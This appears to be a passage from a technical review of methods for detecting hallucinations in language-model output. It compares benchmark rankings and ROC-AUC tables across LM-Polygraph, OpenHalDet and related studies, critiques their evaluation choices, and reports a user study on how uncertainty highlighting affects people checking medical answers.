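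The two tests differ in several other ways. HalluEntity uses full biographies and averages token scores over very short units, including function words, while MUCH uses short answers and multiplies token scores over longer pieces, leaving out stop words. Yeh and colleagues also used a smaller NLI model. Measuring the effect of the stand-in alone would require scoring the same text with the writing model's probabilities and then with another model's, keeping everything else the same.

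### Rankings in LM-Polygraph and OpenHalDet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LM-Polygraph library's own benchmark. Its claim-level part has 818 samples, which a language model split into claims. CCP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74 on that part's English text by Mistral 7B, close to its result on MUCH.

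Rankings of whole answers depend more on the grader. The first LM-Polygraph paper (2023) graded answers with ROUGE-L and an embedding-based score, and ranked the plain probability of the answer highly. Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias inflated this result. The later benchmark used AlignScore, which their human ratings support.

OpenHalDet, the 2026 comparison in which semantic entropy did worse than ungrouped entropy on question answering, also covers summarization, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. The table gives ROC-AUCs averaged over all 17 datasets, based on figures from Li and colleagues.

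| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND, a trained probe | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SAR | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

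The probes scored highest, but their training gave them an advantage. Li and colleagues trained them on 60 percent of each dataset and tested them on another 20 percent, using GPT-4o-mini's labels for both. A probe can therefore learn GPT-4o-mini's labeling patterns, including its mistakes. No training-free method was best on all four models.

The SAR results aren't comparable with those in MUCH. To save time, Li and colleagues used only the part of SAR that compares whole answers, without the token weights. They left out CCP.

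The low scores for semantic entropy may also be partly due to how the benchmark weights samples. As described, each sample's weight is proportional to its probability, apparently without any correction for length. This can hide almost any disagreement between long answers. For example, if two long solutions disagree and have log probabilities of −40 and −50 nats, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the entropy is 0.0005 nats. Weighting them equally would give 0.69 nats.

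Scores near 0.5 in this benchmark may be inflated. None of the more than 1,000 ROC-AUCs for these four models is below 0.5, although a useless detector should fall below it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation reversed any score that pointed the wrong way, which makes a useless detector look informative on a small test set. For example, the test part of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, has only about 33 answers. A detector that scored those answers at random would have an average ROC-AUC of about 0.58 if every result below 0.5 were reversed.

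### How many alternatives a detector needs

Token scores require access to the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of these probabilities, but commercial interfaces return only a few, as in the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.1 described earlier.

Detectors often work nearly as well with a short list of likely tokens as with a longer one. Dentan and colleagues published the 24 most likely tokens at each position, so others can test new methods without generating the answers again. Token entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.733 with the first five tokens and 0.737 with all 24. CCP improved from 0.772 with ten tokens to 0.775 with 24, while its extra time rose from 124 to 197 percent.

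Probes and Focus rely on hidden states or attention weights, which are harder to get than probabilities, so these methods are mostly limited to those who run the model. Dentan and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, because the company that generates an answer has full access to the model and should be responsible for checking the answer.

### Do people check marked answers better?

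A good ranking helps readers only if they respond to it sensibly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before they decided.

The first group saw no uncertainty estimate. The second saw one number for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a number for each reasoning step, and the fourth saw doubtful words in red.

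| Display | Agreed with the model | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| Single words | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

Marking words made people agree with the model more often. Marking reasoning steps made them search less and open fewer links, perhaps because the diagram made the answer seem already checked. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who saw a number for the whole answer or for each step were less confident in their own answers. Some participants found the red words a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

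The study doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays didn't all use the same kind of score. The scores for whole answers and reasoning steps came from asking the model how certain it was. The red highlighting on words came from raw token probabilities, averaged over the tokens in each word. It therefore reflected doubt about wording as well as facts, and no participant saw a score designed to separate the two. Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't choose answers whose uncertainty matched their correctness, so the marks may have been too inaccurate to help. The reasoning steps were arguments for or against the answer, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to marks on single factual claims.
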